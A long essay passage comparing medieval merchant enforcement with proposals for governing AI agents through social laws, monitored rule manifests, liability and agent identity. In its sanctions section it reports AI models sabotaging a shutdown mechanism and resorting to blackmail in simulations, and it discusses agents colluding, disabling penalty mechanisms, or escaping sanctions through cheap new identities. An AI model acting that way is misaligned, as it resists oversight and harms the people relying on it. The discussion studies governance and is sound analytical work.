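The case for private enforcement is stronger for the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. These merchants sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the price. Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the traders controlled their agents through a "coalition" based on reputation, in which an agent who cheated one member could expect the others not to hire him.

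A merchant can have a selfish reason to turn away a capable agent who cheated somebody else, because that agent may have less to lose by cheating again. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10. His present job is worth 6 to him, and an honest name brings him future work from other merchants worth another 6. He would lose 12 by stealing, so he stays honest. An agent whom the other merchants already shun would lose only 6, so he will steal unless his employer pays him much more. The merchant does better to avoid him, even if he doesn't care about the earlier victim and nobody would punish him for hiring a cheat. But this works only if the merchant expects the others to shun the cheat too, because a cheat they would all still hire has as much to lose as an honest agent.

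In *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) claim that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. In their view, the traders combined reputation with legal action much as European merchants did. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends his examples one by one. In one of them, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling another man's money, complained in a letter that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in those lands would do business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie take a reference to what people had said in a "court" as evidence of a legal case. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. The word alone doesn't settle whether there was a legal case, but the letter is plainly mostly about Abūn's reputation.

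Greif also counts lawsuits. He finds at most six court records of trade disputes in a collection of 745 documents, and at most four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. By contrast, 13 cases concern agents who died abroad. Such deaths always went to court, but they would have been rarer than agency relationships, since one merchant could hire many agents.

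But there would be few lawsuits whether the courts were useless or so effective that nobody dared to cheat. Greif makes this point himself, so he also relies on evidence that the Jewish courts were weak. They had trouble finding people who fled, awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the surviving papers are a biased sample, because Muslim courts kept records in Arabic script, which people had less reason to leave in a synagogue. Greif answers that many papers in Arabic script survive anyway. Those papers and Jewish records show the leading trader of the period using courts over inheritances, but never over a dispute with an agent.

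In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes successive versions of his critics' paper. In 2008 they called the legal system the "main" way the traders enforced contracts. By 2012 they held that nobody could draw sensible conclusions about its relative importance. Greif is a party to the dispute, but this change leaves much less to disagree about. Later work hasn't settled the question. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 letters and argued that tight clusters of traders, linked by a few bridging contacts, might have supported trade with little or no use of public courts. Goldberg (2012) describes traders who used both gossip and legal mechanisms.

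The two may have depended on each other. Greif accepts that courts made cheating public and helped define it. When an accusation led people in Tunisia to withhold money they owed a trader, Yaḥyā, he wanted the court to clear his name. A court that does this is a classification institution in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, and it could have mattered greatly to the traders even if it rarely forced anyone to pay.

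### Athens and Shasta County

Classical Athens had busy courts but very little policing. Federica Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast applied the 2012 model to the city in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015). Athens had no public prosecution service, so citizens brought charges themselves. Large juries of ordinary citizens heard both sides in public and voted without discussing the case. Plaintiffs who won damages usually had to collect the money themselves. Carugati and her colleagues argue that these institutions made the community's judgments common knowledge and gave citizens reasons to help enforce them.

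Athens fits the model better than Champagne does, because a public body classified the acts and private people did much of the enforcing. Still, officials ran the prison and carried out executions, and a loser who resisted payment could also owe the city a penalty. Much of what we know about the trials comes from speeches that give one side of the case and usually leave out the verdict, so it is easier to show how Athenians could have enforced a judgment than how often they did. The courts also protected citizens far better than slaves, as one would expect if a legal order only has to satisfy the people whose help it needs.

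Ranchers in Shasta County also settled disputes without court judgments. In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson studied what happened when cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land. The law generally made the cattle's owner liable for the damage in some parts of the county, but usually not in others if the land was unfenced. Ellickson found that this difference hardly affected how neighbours settled disputes. Throughout the county, they thought owners should control their animals and make up for any harm. They rarely sued one another. Instead, they kept rough mental accounts of favours and damage, gossiped about people who fell behind, and occasionally threatened or hurt a stray animal.

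The Shasta County case is close to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since the ranchers expect to deal with each other for years. It also shows that people can share a standard of wrongdoing without getting it from a legal institution. But Ellickson confined his theory to the everyday affairs of close-knit groups, and the ranchers still relied on the state for title to their land. Of the four cases, this one comes nearest to showing that decentralised enforcement can be enough, though only for small losses among neighbours. None of the four shows that it would be enough for a large society of strangers.

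### Why did they end up with different institutions?

In *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order*, Levinson (2017) argues that, from some methodological perspectives, an explanation of legal order has to be game-theoretic because it must show how obeying the law can serve people's interests. He objects that game theory cannot predict or explain "the size and shape of cooperative equilibria". The folk theorem suggests the same, and the merchants' history supports it. The merchants all had to trust people who might soon be far away, but they relied on different arrangements. Champagne had the count's courts, the Maghribis seem to have relied largely on their reputation within a wide group, and the Genoese, according to Greif, relied on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent.

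Greif attributes the difference between the Maghribis and the Genoese to culture. Maghribi traders expected everyone to punish a cheat, while Genoese traders expected only the victim and those close to him to do so. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that the Maghribis held more collectivist beliefs. Even if Greif is right, those beliefs come from outside the game, so Levinson's objection still applies.

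Once a historian takes the beliefs as given, however, the theory does make predictions. If everyone shuns cheats, an agent who also invests his own money through other traders has more to lose, so merchants should prefer to hire fellow merchants. Greif found that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in the records worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in twelfth-century Genoa. Merchants should also avoid outsiders, who have no future jobs in the group to lose. At most ten of at least 550 known Maghribi partners and agents were Muslims, whereas in Genoa between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese handled at least 18.3 per cent of the value sent abroad through agents. These last two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first counts people of another faith and the second counts money handled by people from other places. Still, the evidence suggests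 that game theory can help identify which equilibrium a society was in, even if the theory could not have predicted that equilibrium.

Enemark (2013), in *Can Legal Actors Play Equilibrium Strategies?*, doubts that people involved with the law can work out equilibria. Doing so often takes a great deal of information and calculation, and a scholar modelling their choices also needs to know their incentives precisely. He thinks both requirements are rarely met, especially for jurors, litigants and criminals.

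The difficulty of calculation seems less serious for the groups described here, because people can reach an equilibrium by habit or imitation without computing it. A trader in Milgrom and colleagues' model only has to ask whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, and a rancher can copy the neighbours. The lack of precise payoffs is a bigger problem. Nobody knows how much merchants in Champagne gained by cheating or how much it cost them to complain. Milgrom and colleagues chose plausible values to show that their system could work, and admitted that they lacked the data to show it was the cheapest.

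## What has been proposed for groups of AI agents?

Most of the proposals would give AI agents something like law, from traffic rules for robots to published codes with automatic fines. Designers can settle the rules before the agents meet, an advantage that merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs didn't have. But no single designer controls all the agents, because they work for different people.

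Suppose four rival manufacturers buy the same valve from one supplier, which makes 120 a week. Each firm needs 25 a week and leaves the buying to an AI agent. An agent might fail its own firm, for example by ordering the wrong valve. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has mostly dealt with this kind of failure.

But the agents can also do harm by serving their firms well. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 3 for its firm if all four agents buy only what they need, 5 if it alone hoards, 1 if it hoards along with others, and 0 if it holds back while others hoard. If all four understand perfectly what their firms want, they will all hoard, and each firm will get 1 instead of 3. The agents could also agree not to bid against each other, which would benefit every firm at the expense of the supplier, whom none of them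 represents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that machine agents will often act for particular people and affect others.

Agents with different owners already meet in large numbers. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes OpenClaw, software people use to run their own agents on the internet, and Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents. Nobody coordinates these agents centrally. About 12 per cent of those registered on Moltbook were active during the period one group of researchers studied.

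### Traffic laws for robots

In the early 1990s, a Stanford project planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used this project to explain why a single programmer could not plan everything, because nobody would control all the robots and the set of robots would keep changing. The robots could negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might then have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed "social laws", which each programmer obeys and expects the others to obey. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head-on.

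A good law prevents collisions and still lets the robots do their work. On a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, one law sends every robot along the same winding route through all the squares. The robots never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. A better law also keeps the robots circulating, but lets each choose its own path for part of the circuit. If there are fewer robots than rows, every robot can reach any goal within 4*n* steps, or 400 on this grid, even if it can't sense the others.

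In the general model, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action under a given condition. The designer chooses a set of focal states (unrelated to Schelling's focal points) that agents may need to move between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents legally do.

Suppose a law forbids any agent to buy more than L valves a week. L must be at least 25, or no firm can get what it needs. The other three agents may buy first and take 3L between them, so 120 − 3L must also be at least 25. Any cap from 25 to 31 is therefore useful. At 32, three agents could take 96 and leave the fourth with 24. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) later studied how to choose among several useful laws, using minimality and simplicity as criteria.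 Minimality would presumably favour 31, which restricts the agents least.

Useful laws are harder to find when agents have many possible states. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding them is NP-complete in general, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes manageable under some restrictions, such as few focal states with short, predictable plans between them. Designers also need to solve it only once, before the agents start work.

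### Will rivals obey?

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that programmers would obey the law. That is reasonable within one university department, but a firm that gains by hoarding has little reason to build an agent that doesn't hoard. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), Tennenholtz acknowledged that the theory had neglected this problem, and defined a stable social law as one that no agent has an incentive to break as long as the others keep it.

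He assumed cautious agents, which judge each action by its worst possible result. With such agents, a law that leaves some freedom can be more stable than one that dictates every move. Suppose two agents buy from a supplier that releases valves every morning and every afternoon. If both buy only what they need, each gets a payoff of 3, whichever release they use. Each can also afford to buy all the valves in one release. An agent that does so gets 5 if its rival was going to buy from that release, and only 2 otherwise, because it has paid to store the extra valves without depriving its rival of any.

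A rule that both must buy in the morning is unstable, since either agent could get 5 by buying up the whole morning release. Any other fixed timetable fails for the same reason. But if the law forbids hoarding and lets each agent choose when to buy, a hoarder can't be sure when its rival will buy. Hoarding might leave it with only 2, so a cautious agent prefers the guaranteed 3 it gets by obeying.

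An agent that goes by its average payoff would break the law if it thought its rival equally likely to buy at either time, because it would expect 3.5 from hoarding. Tennenholtz defended the assumption that agents are cautious by pointing out that they often have to guarantee a delivery to a client. This is plausible for some firms, but others would accept a risk for a higher average. He also showed that some games have no stable law. The original hoarding game has no stable law that guarantees everyone 3, because an agent that knows the others will obey can be sure of getting 5 by breaking it.

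### Blocking a violation or punishing it

In the 2000s, computer scientists began to design systems for agents that might break the rules. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, defined the new field as the intersection of research on norms and research on groups of agents. A tutorial by Boella, Grossi and van der Torre repeats their definition of a normative multiagent system, in which agents "can decide whether to follow" explicit norms.

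Some of this work produced electronic institutions, which Noriega describes in *Fencing the Open Fields* as devices for regulating how agents interact. Designers could set out roles and rules in a program called ISLANDER, and another program, AMELI, applied them as the agents interacted. Designers generally assumed that they could not see or control the inner workings of other people's agents, so they had to work from observable behaviour.

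A supplier with such a system could make it refuse any order that takes an agent past 31 valves, which researchers call regimentation. The supplier could instead accept the order and fine the firm afterwards, which researchers call enforcement. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, a paper on enforcement in electronic institutions, points out that regimentation guarantees compliance but leaves no norm to obey or break, and that a regimented norm is "just a fact" to the agent.

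Enforcement allows violations that do more good than harm. If pipes burst at a hospital that one of the firms supplies, that firm's agent might rightly buy 50 valves and accept the fine, but a system that refuses the order would prevent this. Regimentation also works only for acts that software can recognise in advance. An ordering system can count valves, but it may not detect that an agent has arranged for a friendly firm to buy 30 more. Under enforcement, that agent can at least be fined later if somebody finds out.

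### A reward is an incomplete contract

Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, which scores what the system does. In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the boycott model, compared a reward function to an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. A firm might reward its AI agent for securing 25 valves at the lowest price and forget to rule out bribes. It may make the same omission when it hires a human buyer, but courts, customs and professional standards supply the missing terms, and the buyer knows roughly what they require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on how to build AI that could fill the gaps in its instructions in a similar way.

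Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply this argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. They explain that nobody can write a complete contract, because people cannot foresee every case or verify every relevant fact, and drafting terms for every case would cost too much. Because of such gaps, for example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to give long answers because they score higher, even when they don't help.

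Stańczak and colleagues propose that models learn social norms and keep up as these change. Developers would look for fair ways to combine the preferences of different groups, rather than impose a single standard. Models would also criticise and rewrite their own answers using a constitution, a written list of principles. Much of this depends on normative competence, the theory's term for the ability to find out which acts a community punishes and adjust accordingly. Stańczak and colleagues note that existing models mostly reflect Western values, so an agent may learn the norms of the wrong community.

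The contract argument concerns one model and one principal, so it does not by itself solve the valve problem. A firm could complete its agent's contract by adding that it wants its rivals to run short, and an agent that followed those wishes perfectly would hoard. A more complete contract protects the other firms only if the extra terms come from rules that all four share. Stańczak and colleagues discuss a related objection to their own approach, that treating alignment as a contract hides the political question of who decides what a model should aim for.

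Dafoe and colleagues had already asked for more research on cases where agents' interests conflict. They listed four things that help agents cooperate: mutual understanding, communication, credible commitments and institutions. They used "institutions" to mean the beliefs, norms and rules that shape how members of a group behave, including informal norms, central authorities and reputation systems. They wanted to know how groups of humans and machines would devise and enforce norms, and how an agent could apply a norm to unfamiliar partners and circumstances. They set out a research agenda rather than a design, and warned that agents that cooperate well might also collude against outsiders.

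### Published rules outside the agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose putting the rules outside the agents, in an institution that monitors what they do. One reason is that they doubt training can make agents reliable. They cite simulations in which models released in 2025 resorted to blackmail while acknowledging that it broke the rules. They also argue that agents that behave well alone may collude once they interact.

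A public manifest contains the rules, including whom each rule applies to, what it prohibits and when, and the penalty for breaking it. For the valves, a rule might be that a buyer who orders more than 31 in a week loses part of a deposit. A program called the Oracle checks logs of the agents' actions and messages for violations, and another called the Controller imposes penalties. A "governance graph" defines the statuses an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. In one version, repeated violations move an agent from Active to Warning, then to Fined and finally to Suspended, and good conduct can restore it to Active. A simpler version has only Active and Suspended, so a minor lapse gets the same penalty as forming a cartel.

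The penalty has to exceed what an agent could gain by deviating from the outcome that is best for the group. Here the gain is 2. The penalty has to be larger if the Oracle misses some violations, as with the court's fine. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that complying becomes each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do, but their proof shows only that complying is best for an agent if the others comply.

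The difference matters when agents fear running out. Suppose an agent that holds back while others hoard gets −2 instead of 0. It then gains 2 by hoarding if the others hold back, and 3 if they hoard. With a penalty of 2.5, an agent will hold back if it expects the others to, but will hoard and take the penalty if it expects them to hoard. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the penalty alone does not determine which one the agents reach. The manifest might still help as a focal point.

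Pierucci and colleagues say that their framework works whatever goals the agents have. That holds for suspension, because a suspended agent can't buy valves, but fines deter an agent only if it, or the firm behind it, minds paying. Designers also need to know roughly how much an agent gains by hoarding so that they can set the penalty higher.

They also argue that an institution is easier to check than the agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, but designers need to verify the graph only once and then track each agent's standing. However, if hoarding benefits an agent more when there are more rivals to deprive, a penalty that deters four agents may not deter a hundred, and the designers will have to check again. In a companion paper, members of the same team test the framework on pricing agents in a simulated market.

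### Institutions for agents that can be copied

Human institutions usually rest on the assumption that each participant is one lasting person. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that this assumption may not hold for AI agents, because their owners may be able to copy an agent's skills exactly and cheaply. They argue that familiar institutions such as auctions and markets are part of a much larger range of possible institutions, which researchers should map and search. Their provisional map describes each institution using nine questions, including who holds which position, who owes what to whom, and which outside bodies recognise the result.

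A simulation illustrates the idea with 16 providers of route planning, and one copy of each, serving eight customers. In the first institution, each copy is a new supplier that owns its skills and earns its own pay. In the second, the original provider licenses the copied skill and collects the payment, while temporary programs without accounts do the work. In the third, the copy is a successor that shares the original's duties to customers but does not inherit its money. All three institutions completed the same 64 tasks by the same routes at the same times, and differed only in who owned the copies, who owed the work and who got paid.

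The simulation shows that all three arrangements are coherent enough to run. Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that it provides no evidence about incentives or efficiency. Every task succeeded, so no provider had to answer for a copy's failure.

In the valve example, whether the law works could depend on how an institution treats copies. Suppose one firm copies its buying agent. If the copy counts as a fifth buyer with its own cap of 31, four buyers can take all 120 valves before the last one orders, and the law is no longer useful. If the copy shares the original's cap, nothing changes. But the supplier can apply a shared cap only if it can tell which agents belong to the same firm.

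Ruan's broader proposal uses the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons to derive sixteen kinds of institution that a society of agents should have, from education to courts. Ruan divides these into 64 functions and finds at most 19 per cent of them in the OpenClaw ecosystem. This figure depends on accepting the list, and it doesn't show which of the missing institutions matter most. Ruan also stresses that the list sets out what a viable society needs and isn't a prediction that agents will comply.

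### Where to put the rule

The main practical difference between these proposals is whether designers build the rule into the environment, back it with sanctions, or have the agents internalize it.

| Where the rule is | How a cap of 31 valves would work | Who proposes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment | The ordering system refuses the 32nd valve | Designers of electronic institutions that use regimentation | A system that handles every order and can recognise a forbidden one |
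| In sanctions | The order goes through, and the agent or its firm pays a penalty | Pierucci and colleagues; designers of electronic institutions that use enforcement | Detection, and somebody who minds the penalty |
| In the agent | The agent does not order a 32nd valve | Shoham and Tennenholtz; Stańczak and colleagues | Developers who all install the rule, by programming or training that works |

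Some proposals combine these methods. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal model, a forbidden action leads to no next state, as if the environment had ruled it out. In practice, nothing physically stops a robot from driving on the left, so the law depends on programmers writing it into their robots. Suspending an agent both punishes it and prevents it from taking some actions. Where a game has one of Tennenholtz's stable laws, cautious agents will follow it without a barrier or a penalty.

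A rule can also move between users, software and the agents themselves. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of file-sharing networks, where users might at first refuse to share with people who don't share their own files, and the network's software can later apply the same rule by limiting those people's service. Pierucci and colleagues would also like to build rules into the agents, by training new models on the behaviour of agents that have worked under sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about training.

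Somebody has to want the rule, wherever it is placed. If it is built into the agents, each firm decides whether to install it. A firm that leaves it out gets 5 while the others get 0, so the firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as their agents did. If the rule is built into the ordering system, the supplier has to add it, but it may have little reason to if it can sell all 120 valves whether or not anyone hoards. If the rule relies on sanctions, somebody has to run the Controller. Unlike Basu's officer, who gained by ignoring violations, the program has no motive of its own to do so, but the people who can rewrite the manifest or switch the program off may have one.

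## Can legal sanctions reach an AI agent?

Courts can already penalise the people and companies behind an AI agent if someone can trace the agent to them. Penalising the agent itself is harder. A penalty deters only if its target can be identified, still exists when the penalty is imposed, has something to lose, and foresees the loss and cares about it. A merchant who cheated at the Champagne fairs met all these conditions. His customers knew his name, he hoped to trade there again, and he could work out what he would lose if he were banned.

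### How agents measure up

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route. It is hard to say which agent did wrong, or even how many there were.

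Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an action to the human principal behind it. "Thick" identification divides the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

Many agents exist only for a single task. One that runs for years may change completely as its developer updates the model and its user rewrites its instructions. Agents also usually own nothing, because the law does not treat them as persons who can hold property. But they need computing power, accounts and permissions, and an agent that loses these can't finish its work.

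A sanction can work through this dependence. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can deter an agent that feels neither fear nor pain, as long as the agent pursues a goal, learns that an action would deprive it of resources it needs, and chooses another action. They built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal payoffs change. Such a demonstration can show that models respond to penalties they are told about, but not that an agent at work would look for penalties nobody has mentioned.

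They also cite an experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held the only copy of them. At least some models seem to treat the loss of one copy as less serious if others survive. The experiment also illustrates how an AI agent could respond to a threatened penalty by disabling the mechanism that would impose it.

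Which copies of an AI agent the law should punish depends on whether they share goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law should punish only the wrongdoer. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. In that case, the law should punish both. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair, and outsiders can't easily tell which, because agents with different goals may behave alike.

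### Returning under a new name

Hadfield and Weingast's seller stays honest because cheating saves it 4, while a joint boycott in the next period costs it 6, or 5.4 in today's terms when δ is 0.9. Now let the seller be an AI agent that can return in the next period under a new name, at a cost of *k*, without the buyers recognising it. Cheating then costs it 0.9*k* in today's terms instead of 5.4. The threat of a boycott deters it only if

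0.9*k* > 4, or *k* > 4.44.

If a new name costs 1, the seller gains a net 3.1 each time it cheats, and it can cheat at every opportunity. If a new name costs more than 6, the seller does better to wait out the boycott than to buy a new name, so raising the cost, *k*, any further makes no difference.

For software, *k* may be close to zero. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. Buyers could respond by paying newcomers less for a while, but a seller on probation has little reputation to lose and might cheat at once. An entry fee of 4.5 would deter cheating, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. A refundable bond would cost them less. An honest seller who gets 4.5 back after one period loses only 0.45 from the delay, while a cheat forfeits the whole bond. If buyers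 catch only half of all cheating, the bond has to exceed 8.9.

Copying creates a further problem if a copy inherits a good reputation but not a bad one. The owner of a trusted AI seller could copy it, let the copy cheat, and delete the copy while the original goes on trading. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when copies should inherit liabilities and reputation. To prevent the cheating in this example, a copy's offences would also have to count against the original.

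### Penalising the principal

The simplest response to disposable agents is to penalise whoever uses or makes them. Under agency law, a principal is generally liable for what an agent does with the principal's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as an employer's agent by supplying AI software for screening job applicants to proceed. If that claim succeeds, liability could reach suppliers as well as users.

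Negligence law requires reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A firm might argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues respond that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open legal question whether firms that deploy agents should face strict liability, and warn that firms that cannot manage or insure the risk may avoid using agents.

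Suppose a firm's sales agent causes harm averaging 2 a week, and a human supervisor who costs 1 a week would reduce this to 0.5. If the firm uses the agent, it will hire the supervisor under either strict liability or negligence. Strict liability costs the firm 1.5 a week with a supervisor and 2 without. Under negligence it pays only for the supervisor, because a court would hold it liable only if it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. But if the agent earns the firm only 1.2 a week, the firm will give it up under strict liability and keep it under negligence, leaving other people to bear the remaining harm of 0.5.

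Neither rule acts on the agent directly. An agent whose goal is to close as many sales as possible loses nothing when its firm pays damages a year later. Its behaviour changes only if the firm instructs it differently or restricts what it can do, or if the developer retrains the model.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding an AI agent's principal liable will not be enough. They compare this to a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murderous rampage but could do nothing to the employee. Wal-Mart often couldn't have foreseen the crime, whereas the employee could have prevented it by not committing it. They argue that making a principal pay for harm it could not practicably have prevented does not deter that harm.

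This goes too far where liability is strict. Even if supervision were useless, the firm above would have to pay 2 a week, so it would stop using an agent that earned it less than that. The analogy also leaves out that a developer can retrain a model and so change every later copy, while Wal-Mart can't rewrite its employees' motives. If retraining works, a penalty on the developer may influence AI agents more than a penalty on an employer influences its staff.

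Other principals are out of reach because they live abroad, have no money or are difficult to find. Liability also gives principals a reason to hide. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users would prefer agents that are hard to trace to them, in case something goes wrong.

### The case for existing law

Several legal scholars would keep responsibility with people. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2015 that law's key question was how to allocate rights and duties "among human beings" when robots and AI cause injuries. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argued in 2025 that existing technical and commercial infrastructure already does much to constrain problematic agents. Maarten Herbosch found legal personhood for agents less appealing because agents were still limited and needed constant human consultation. Arbel and colleagues reply that this assessment already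 seems dated, since agents can now complete software tasks that take experts hours.

Existing law works best when an agent does wrong for its firm's benefit. If a seller's agent cuts corners to raise profits, the firm keeps the gain and can forbid the practice, and it will if it expects to pay more in damages than it gains. The agent needs no assets or lasting identity, as long as someone can connect it to the firm. Existing law does less when the agent breaks the law against the firm's wishes, because the firm already wanted to prevent this and failed. The argument over whether to sanction agents directly is mostly about this second kind of harm.

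### Giving the agent something to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that identifiable people own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and hold the cryptographic keys that prove an action is the A-corp's. The agent in charge could give other agents limited authority, for example to make purchases of up to $100. The law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, even if a subordinate agent had gone rogue.

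If a court seized an A-corp's assets, the agents running it would find it harder to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents that shared their goals. A-corps whose agents chose badly would lose their assets and close. Arbel and colleagues expect these pressures to produce companies that behave like single agents, without any court having to decide how many agents they contain.

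The argument is more convincing for an agent with long-term plans than for one with a brief task, which may finish before anyone seizes the company's assets. It also depends on the money staying in the company, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might withdraw all the assets and wind the company up. Their proposal would normally limit owners' liability to what they had invested, but courts could pursue owners who underfunded an A-corp or used it to hide fraud.

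An agent that creates a new A-corp also gets a new name. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital requirements to discourage agents from creating too many. In the seller example, the amount at risk has to exceed 4.44, and it would have to rise with what an agent could gain by cheating. A flat registration fee that deterred a small shop's agent would not deter one that managed a large investment fund.

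They don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. Pedestrians can't choose which AI-driven car might hit them, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. The proposal would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to register, and businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers joined a boycott only to protect their own future trade, but these businesses would also risk a penalty for dealing with an unregistered agent.

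Some of the necessary technology could work without a new kind of company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company. A separate agent ID would distinguish each running instance and could list the safety checks it had passed. Existing tools do only part of this. An OAuth token, which lets software act through a user's account, works for one service and can't connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

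With these identifiers, a website could exclude a particular agent, or give agents a separate entrance from humans and close that entrance if a malicious program began to spread. Chan and colleagues also discuss ways to undo an agent's actions, which would reduce the need for punishment. If reversing a transaction cut the gain from cheating from 4 to 1, a new name would have to cost only a little over 1.1 for the threat of a boycott to work.

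*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that uses biometric checks to identify an agent's operator and cryptographic proofs to show which code the agent is running. An operator could still change the code, but the new agent should be traceable to the same person. This is probably the most promising way to raise *k*, because it ties names that are very easy to create to people, who can't copy themselves.

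Identifiers can also mislead. The Moltbook data breach, which Ruan mentions, exposed the access tokens of 1.5 million agents. A thief who has one of these tokens may be able to act in another agent's name, so the law could punish the wrong party. Certificates can mislead too if the certifier is careless. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TrustARC were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Tracing agents to people also threatens whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous, so Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only when necessary.

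| Sanction | What it changes for the principal | What it changes for the agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for negligence | Gives it a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost | Nothing, unless the principal or developer intervenes | No reasonable precaution would have helped |
| Strict liability | Also gives it a reason to give up agents that do more harm than they are worth | Nothing, unless the principal or developer intervenes | The principal is insolvent or untraceable |
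| Seizing a bond or an A-corp's assets | Costs it what it invested | Takes away resources it needs | The task is over, or the owner has withdrawn the money |
| Exclusion from a service or market | Costs it business until it can send a replacement | Stops it from working there | A new identity is cheap |

### Penalties that arrive too late

A delayed penalty also deters less. If the boycott of the seller started four periods later, its cost in today's terms would fall from 5.4 to about 3.5, less than the 4 the seller saves by cheating. The discount factor can represent the chance that the agent will still be running in the next period. For agents that trade every few seconds and often shut down after a task, four periods could pass before any human noticed the offence.

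Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register every agent as a legal object attached to an identified person or company. Digital legal instruments would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each act against them as it happens, taking account of current legislation and court decisions. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" for revoking an agent's authority.

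This design relies more on regimentation, or blocking forbidden acts, than on deterrence, so it could restrain an agent that doesn't care about penalties. A program can check a spending limit exactly, but it has to interpret a standard such as reasonable care, and it may do so wrongly. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and agents that never register are the ones most in need of a check. They leave empirical testing as an open question.

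### Lawsuits and standards so far

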